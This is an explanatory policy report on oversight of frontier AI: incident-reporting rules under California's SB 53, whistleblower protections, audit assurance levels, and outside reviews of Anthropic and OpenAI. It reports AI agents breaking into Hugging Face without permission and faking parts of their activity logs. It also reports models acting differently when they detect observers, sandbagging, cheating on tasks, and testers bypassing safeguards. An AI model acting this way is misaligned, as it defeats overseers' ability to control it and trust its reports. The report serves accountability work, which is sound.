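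One answer is to set different deadlines for different incidents. A developer might have 72 hours to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, but could report the number of attempts it contained every three months. A company could then deal with an emergency first and write the full account later, as Arnold and Llerena also recommend. This rule would have required a prompt report of the Hugging Face break-in. But the alert of 27 June concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, so it would have been counted in a quarterly total that arrived too late. Requiring developers to report such alerts in time would mean lowering the threshold for urgent reports, which would produce many more of them.

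Research offers limited help in choosing that threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found many proposals with conflicting designs and goals, but no earlier comprehensive analysis of when each design is appropriate. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted its own framework for faster reporting of misbehaviour by its models, but it can change that framework at any time.

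### Employees who speak up

A reporting duty works only if the developer admits that an incident happened. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* had predicted that the state would have to rely on whistleblowers to find out.

SB 53 protects *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to forbid one. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a protected disclosure requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken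 the Act.

The employee may take this information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens the whistleblower rules. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher had seen agents going online without permission in late May and wanted to tell the attorney general. The researcher could not have pointed to a missed deadline, because under California's reading of the law the company had no incident to report. To be protected, the researcher would have had to show a specific danger of catastrophe or a breach of OpenAI's own published framework.

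Many people who might notice a problem are not covered. Contractors and outside testers are excluded because they are not employees. A salesperson who learns that a safety filter is off for business customers is excluded because the job does not involve managing catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would protect the salesperson for reporting a suspected violation to the government, but not for warning about something dangerous that is legal. In their August letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI for broader protection, covering any employee who reports unlawful or harmful conduct.

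People who fear retaliation can also try to stay anonymous. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees, with monthly updates on the investigation and quarterly briefings for directors. Anyone, including a contractor or an outside researcher, can use the state's confidential web portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials must review developers' incident reports but are not required to review those from the public.

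Europe's AI Office has an anonymous tool for reporting AI Act breaches. It is open to people with a professional connection to a model provider, a wider group than California's covered employees. They can write in any EU language, upload documents and receive messages through a secure inbox, according to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). Legal protection from retaliation is being phased in, so anonymity may have been the main safeguard for some early users.

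## What does an independent audit examine?

An independent audit can cover anything from one model's answers to a whole company. The most detailed proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of audit based on what auditors see and how much they must trust the company. It recommends the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at either level could catch mistakes and carelessness, but probably not deliberate deception.

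### Four kinds of work called an audit

| Activity | What the outsider does | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Sends requests to the model and studies its answers | Will this version help with a dangerous task? | Other versions, and risks inside the company |
| Checking the company's own tests | Reruns the tests, or reviews their design and the reasoning from them | Do the published results hold up? | Dangers the company never tested for |
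| Compliance review | Compares what staff do with what the safety framework promises | Did the company keep its own rules? | Whether the rules are good enough |
| Examining the whole organisation | Studies models, computers, security and decision-making together | How risky is the company overall? | Anything the auditor did not sample, or that staff hid |

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to verify safety protocols and legal compliance. This work is closest to a compliance review.

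What an auditor finds can depend on which activity they carry out. Ostrow, the invented company, has a filter that works in its chat app but is turned off for business customers. An outsider who tested the chat app would see the filter working. An outsider who reran Ostrow's own test on the app would get about the same score as Ostrow did, and a compliance reviewer might confirm that staff ran the test the framework called for. All three could miss that the filter is off for business customers.

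### What developers ask outsiders to do

The leading developers' own account of outside assessment mostly covers testing models and checking the companies' own tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three purposes that these assessments serve among the association's members.

Some outsiders *confirm* the developer's work. They may rerun a test, which often exposes scoring errors or shows that small changes in wording change the result. They may also ask whether the test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens could measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Other outsiders test the *robustness* of a safety claim with their own methods, such as trying to break through the safeguards. A third group *supplements* the company's staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for internal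 use. This can improve safety, but it doesn't give the public an independent check.

The Forum acknowledges that these methods have limits. Exact replication is difficult because outsiders often can't get a near-identical copy of the model and the full testing procedure. Documents show how a company meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform under stress. Attack testing depends on the testers' skill, and the worst attack may emerge only after release.

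This conception is narrower than Brundage and colleagues' in three ways. The Forum's report leaves out wider auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. It would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and let the developer decide when and in how much depth to provide it. It also allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of the open-ended testing, whereas Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough. Limiting access reduces the risk of leaks, but a company that chooses both the question and the evidence can steer an assessor away from its weakest product, as Ostrow could by hiring someone to test only the chat app.

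### Did the company follow its own framework?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a developer keeps its written promises. It distinguishes this compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which assesses whether the promises would reduce the risk enough. In xAI's case, a compliance reviewer would have objected that the coding model exceeded the 50 percent dishonesty limit, while an adequacy reviewer would have objected to the limit itself.

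The company or its reviewer first has to turn broad promises into things someone can check. Suppose a company promises to keep its *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break that goal into five *controls*:

- two named employees monitor the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents;
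- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and records whether each is in place. Grading the original promise directly takes less work but leaves more to interpretation.

Some promises are too loose for either method. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions, so it could consult nobody and still comply. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the event that triggers a consultation.

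Homewood and colleagues also describe how reviews could range from minimal to comprehensive. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays a release. In the most comprehensive version, technical experts join the accountants and examine the models and daily operations. The company publishes a summary and delays some actions until it complies in key areas. They accept that high-level documents alone provide little assurance. A company could still advertise the minimal version as an independent review, so readers need to know what the reviewer examined.

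### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the compliance paper, define *frontier AI auditing* as work in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. The evaluation matters because a company that claims very little could easily pass an audit that checked only its claims.

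The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. This scope is much broader than catastrophic risk under the state laws. Auditors would examine the company's models, including those that only employees use, as well as its software, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions.

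Audits are this broad to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*, in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor may examine the public model while a riskier one runs internally. Staff may loosen a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a user splits a harmful task across several innocent-looking chats. A product's safeguards also offer little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights and run it without them.

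The four AI Assurance Levels describe how far an auditor has ruled out such errors. The dates and costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor assumes | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; an overview of safeguards; a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
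| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; sample logs; decision records; staff from several departments | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are typical | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any relevant employee, decision or internal message about safety | The monitoring tools work, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
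| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company may take every chance to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that independent tests reproduced the company's results and that staff followed the release procedure for that model. An AAL-3 auditor could confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties have almost no trust in each other, such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

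The limit on detecting deception follows from experience in finance, where auditors have a weak record of finding deliberate fraud. The cost estimates may also be low. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. An entire AAL-1 audit might cost that much. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, that could gain work from the proposal, but its account of what each level can detect is still useful.

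### What each kind of access can confirm

| Access | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model ("black-box") | How this version answered the requests the auditor tried | Whether a better-worded request would succeed |
| Seeing some internals ("grey-box"), such as reasoning text or the probabilities of possible answers | Stronger evidence on whether the model is hiding an ability | Causes that only the full model would show |
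| Seeing all internals ("white-box"), including the weights | Which model the auditor examined, and more about why it behaves as it does | What the company did with other models |
| Training data and computing records | Whether test questions were in the data, and whether the reported training used the stated computing power | Activity missing from the records |
| Documents | What the rules were, who approved a release and what they had been told | Whether staff followed the rules in practice |
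| Interviews | How staff work, and what they never wrote down | Anything employees are afraid to say |

Auditors also need a version of the model without its safeguards. If a filtered model refuses every dangerous request, the auditor learns little about what could happen once someone defeats the filter.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said, because employees can point to the ten documents that matter.

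Employees may also withhold information from auditors. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, and a shared financial interest in releasing the model as reasons. An honest answer can also create legal risk, because a record that staff knew of a danger may help prove negligence. Auditors therefore need to compare what people say with logs and messages, and to offer interviews that employees believe are anonymous.

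### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. An auditor who copied a model's weights or a list of its security flaws could do great damage. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020.

AI audits could use safeguards for confidential information that already exist in other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or its laptops, while software records every file they open. The company can divide the work so that nobody sees all the sensitive material, and contracts can impose penalties for leaks. In mergers, a separate "clean team" reads a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them.

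Auditors have secrets to protect as well, because a company that sees the test questions could train its model to answer them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a method that protects both sides' material inside secure hardware. So far they have used it only on small AI systems not in commercial use. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes another tool, BenchRisk, which rates the quality of tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish the rating without revealing the data.

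Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, the board would receive the full audit report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Arbitrators would settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could draw a negative conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less independent arrangement in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive passages, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An outside arbitrator would address that concern better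 than Anthropic's promise not to redact unfavourable findings for that reason alone.

### One safeguard claim at two levels

Ostrow claims that its filter stops the model from helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen. Its evidence is the score of 98 out of 100.

Even if the score is accurate and the 100 requests were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 percent. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

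Under Brundage and colleagues' description of AAL-1, an auditor of the chat app would want:

- the model's answers to the auditor's own unpublished requests, with the filter on and off;
- the results of a limited effort to get round the filter, for example by rewording requests;
- Ostrow's overview of the filter and its internal report on the original test;
- a signed statement of which products use the filter, and an interview with the person responsible.

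If the tests went well, the auditor could conclude that the filter blocked most requests in the chat app and that a few weeks of testing found no easy way round it, but not that the filter protects every product. The auditor would learn of the gap if the company answered honestly about its business customers, but would probably not detect a false answer, since an AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements.

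At AAL-2 the auditor would add:

- a rerun of some of Ostrow's tests, with logs showing which product staff used and whether they discarded worse results;
- longer attacks by biology specialists, who could remove any safeguard to see what lay behind it;
- a check for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability;
- a comparison of the audited system with the ones customers actually use, including the filter settings;
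- records of the decision to release the model and of past incidents;
- interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, ideally including the two employees who know about the gap.

This auditor could conclude that the score is accurate for the chat app and that the broader claim is false. If Ostrow then extended the filter to business customers, the auditor could confirm that it worked on both products when tested. The auditor might still miss a special version for one government client if nobody sampled it.

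### Are auditors ready?

No agreed standard defines a rigorous frontier AI audit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as access, conflicts of interest and limits on publication. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold" one. Under the September accord between the White House and six companies, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start before the standards they are to check have been set, and they have no deadline for finishing.

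This objection is strong against any auditor who declares a company "safe", but much weaker against one who verifies facts. An auditor can establish whether Ostrow's filter is running without any agreement on an acceptable level of biological risk.

The weakness of current tests is harder to overcome. A more skilled team might find a dangerous ability that the testers missed. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that models given the same tasks behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI laboratories. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

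Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that reviewing random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both sampling and tests that look for problems in advance. The risk that a model behaves differently under observation is most serious at AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on the model's answers. Logs and decision records do not change depending on whether the model detects an observer.

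Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Homewood and colleagues found that specialist evaluators understood frontier models but had no experience of compliance reviews, while large accounting firms had the opposite strengths. The two could work together, but that would cost more and make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers to do some of the work. Until there are more auditors, requiring high-level audits everywhere would encourage hurried ones, a risk Brundage acknowledges.

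An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the things that change faster more often. Auditors would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to monitor filter settings continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and expire when one of them changed. For Ostrow, an automated tool could send test requests through a business account every day and alert the auditor if the filter stopped working. Developers and auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change to the model should invalidate a finding.

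## How much have outside reviewers been able to check?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside reviewers read internal records that testing a public model could not reveal. Each company also limited what the reviewers could examine or publish, so readers cannot check some of the conclusions. Government testers also depend on the developers' consent. Gray Swan, a security startup, tests models without asking for permission, but it has only a customer's access. None of this work is a full audit at any of the four AI Assurance Levels, though METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the second level on one question.

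### The terms side by side

METR carried out the two deepest reviews. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, joined it for the investigation at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | UK and US government testers | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up and paid | Anthropic offered the access; METR took no fee but used free tokens | OpenAI asked for it; METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits | The governments, with each developer's agreement | Gray Swan, on its own initiative |
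| Time | Eleven weeks, with about 2.5 full-time staff | Six days on the premises, over three visits | A limited period around a release | Results posted in December 2026 |
| What the reviewers saw | Training and benchmark data, including scores of unreleased models; about 15 interviews | More than 1,000 full records of what agents did and how they reasoned | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed | How models behaved in 25 scenarios |
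| What they did not see | The unreleased models in action; anything Anthropic declined to provide | OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes | Whatever the developer withholds | Internal models, records and decisions |
| Control of publication | METR wrote the conclusions; Anthropic could remove non-public information | METR and Redwood wrote the conclusions; OpenAI could remove non-public information | Some results appear only in the developer's account | Gray Swan |
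| Main result | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | A detailed account of the agents' behaviour | Safeguards that testers could get round, and two new security flaws | Cheating in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model |

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a company's technology could advance faster than outsiders can assess it.

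METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the team read internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also supplied forecasts of a future model's results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

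Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
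| Composite score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Composite score, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Composite score, with all developers' models in the calculation | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, so the true uncertainty is greater. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

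In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Without the internal scores, a reviewer who relied on staff impressions from interviews could have overstated the change several times over.

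METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up but considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9 and made a one-off jump less plausible. Outsiders could not have produced that evidence by testing public products.

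### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

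According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Readers know that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but they cannot judge how hard it looked or whether the data support that conclusion. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

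Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The safety argument for these redactions is serious. A detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would mainly help companies that want to do the same, and anyone worried about the race should not want it published. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut. A second reviewer with METR's access could check its reading without giving the details to competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

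Outside reviews of this kind can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate outside their developers' control. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR states that, beyond the redactions it notes, no company removed anything important to its conclusions. Companies may have redacted less here because evidence about how well they monitor their agents helps rivals less than evidence about how they train better models.

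### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's second publication at Anthropic shows that a reviewer can learn more from the private version of a document than from the public one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa sets out both passages. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

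The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin when the company itself saw hardly any. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic's account of how close the company was to its early warning threshold, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

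METR has publicly criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 it concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the small sample, the broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The two reviews are good evidence that controlling the redactions did not let Anthropic control what the reviewers concluded.

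However, METR did not publish the August review until 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it discusses. By then Anthropic's staff may have been using newer ones. Brinsa argues that this delay matters more as models do more of the work of building their successors, because oversight can happen only in the interval.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three researchers first worked on OpenAI's premises from 29 to 31 July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back on 5 August. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI had them back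 on 15 August and provided a fuller set.

OpenAI chose the period the team examined, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records the team read came from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI first saw agents going online without permission in late May, before either period.

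The choice of questions limited the review more than the dates did. OpenAI asked about the agents and left its own investigation and planned repairs out of scope. The alert of 27 June fell within the review period, but METR and Redwood did not set out to judge why staff had let the test continue. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that decision.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that, apart from the redactions described in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers therefore lost much less from the OpenAI report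 than from the Anthropic assessment.

OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a reviewer that depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften its wording, and no redaction statement would reveal that pressure.

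Some readers thought the terms too restrictive. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one feared that the method "would fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more. METR itself praises OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted records and for giving the team enough computing power to analyse them quickly, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

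Access to the raw records was valuable, as METR says, because it let the team establish that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which bears on whether California's reporting rule applied. But the critics are right that six days is very short for this much material. Each record was so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

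In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that it drew on METR's outside assessment in its own analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so this statement does not mean that METR approved OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements.

### Government tests before release

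The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Neither has statutory power to demand a model before its release, and both test under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Those agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release.

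A developer may therefore refuse to take part, or submit a model but not provide the version without safeguards, the training details or enough time for a long test. The executive order of June 2026 did not change this, because its scheme for testing models' hacking ability is voluntary too. European law is stronger, because since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

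Government testers can find problems when companies cooperate. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team used publicly known methods to bypass the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

OpenAI reported a more useful result in September 2025, when it said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after release, so the test protected users but did not serve as a check before launch.

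For the same project, OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of a model that refused fewer requests. That is better access than any customer has, but the public knows about it from OpenAI, which decided how much to disclose. These examples are also more than a year old, and they do not show how closely either institute has examined late-2026 models.

The reviewers also have ties to one another and to AI developers. METR is working with the UK institute and has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Only a few organisations have the skill to do this work, so the same people could miss the same kinds of problem in one review after another.

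### Tests that need no permission

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat on their tasks.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

No developer could narrow the scope or redact a bad score. Readers can also compare rival products on the same tasks, which neither METR review allows. One of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a buyer who judged either by the company's name, without a test of that model, could be badly wrong.

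Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, a business that gave the model 1,000 tasks a day could expect about eight cases of cheating daily. The rate may differ in ordinary use, because 25 scenarios can't represent everything people ask agents to do. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and a low score alone doesn't show whether that happened.

Such tests also don't show why a model cheats, what its developer knew or how well the company monitors its own agents. Most importantly, they can't cover models that the public can't use. Gray Swan could have tested every OpenAI product on sale in July 2026 without encountering the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

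A company's terms of service may also forbid outside researchers from probing its models, and few developers promise not to close the accounts of researchers who do so in good faith.

### How close did they come to an audit?

METR's Anthropic work comes close to AAL-2 in the depth of its evidence on research acceleration. It lasted almost three months, and METR compared internal data, private documents and interviews. But an AAL-2 auditor would also test the models, examine the safeguards and look at how staff decided on releases. METR did not set out to do those things, so its conclusion doesn't show that Anthropic is safe overall.

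METR and Redwood read the kind of raw logs from OpenAI that an AAL-2 audit would examine, but they covered only one incident and spent far less time than even an AAL-1 audit normally takes. Their investigation is closest to AAL-1 because OpenAI chose the questions and supplied the data. It would have been a stronger check if it had covered the decisions of the staff who saw the early warnings.

Government testing with the safeguards removed covers the technical part of AAL-1. Covering the rest would require company documents, interviews and a check on which products use which safeguards. Gray Swan's tracker falls below AAL-1 because it relies only on the models' behaviour, although an auditor at any level could use its results.

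Anthropic widened METR's access while the assessment was still under way. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR staff who are present every week could notice changes that a one-off review would miss, and could bring future assessments closer to AAL-2 across more of the company.

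*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is the hardest to answer, since METR can publish criticism, as it did twice in 2026, but cannot stop a release or require Anthropic to keep giving it access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

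## Who should choose, pay and license the auditors?

Under most plans for auditing frontier AI, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois will require annual audits on these terms from 2028. In an experiment with industrial plants in India, auditors became much more honest when someone other than the plant assigned and paid them. California passed two laws in September 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and register them, but developers can still choose their own auditors. A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies.

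### The trouble with paying your own examiner

Suppose two firms bid to audit Ostrow, the invented company whose filter is off for business customers. One always checks every product that a safety claim covers, while the other usually tests whichever product the client suggests. Ostrow's managers can hire the second firm because it is quicker and cheaper, without bribing anyone or even admitting to themselves that they are choosing a weaker audit. The first firm will then lose business until it lowers its standards.

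Even a careful developer has reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, warns that an audit report can show regulators what to investigate and can be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that accounting firms risk their reputations on the accounts they approve. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. The total was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so having thousands of other clients did not protect the firm's judgement either. The partners who handled Enron had far more to lose from upsetting the client than the firm as a whole did.

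Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A listed company still pays its auditor, but its independent directors, rather than its managers, now hire the auditor. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects auditors. Financial auditing, which some people propose as a model for AI, needed a good deal of outside oversight before it regained investors' trust.

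### An experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much payment distorts an audit. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. The regulator accredited the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

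The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements;
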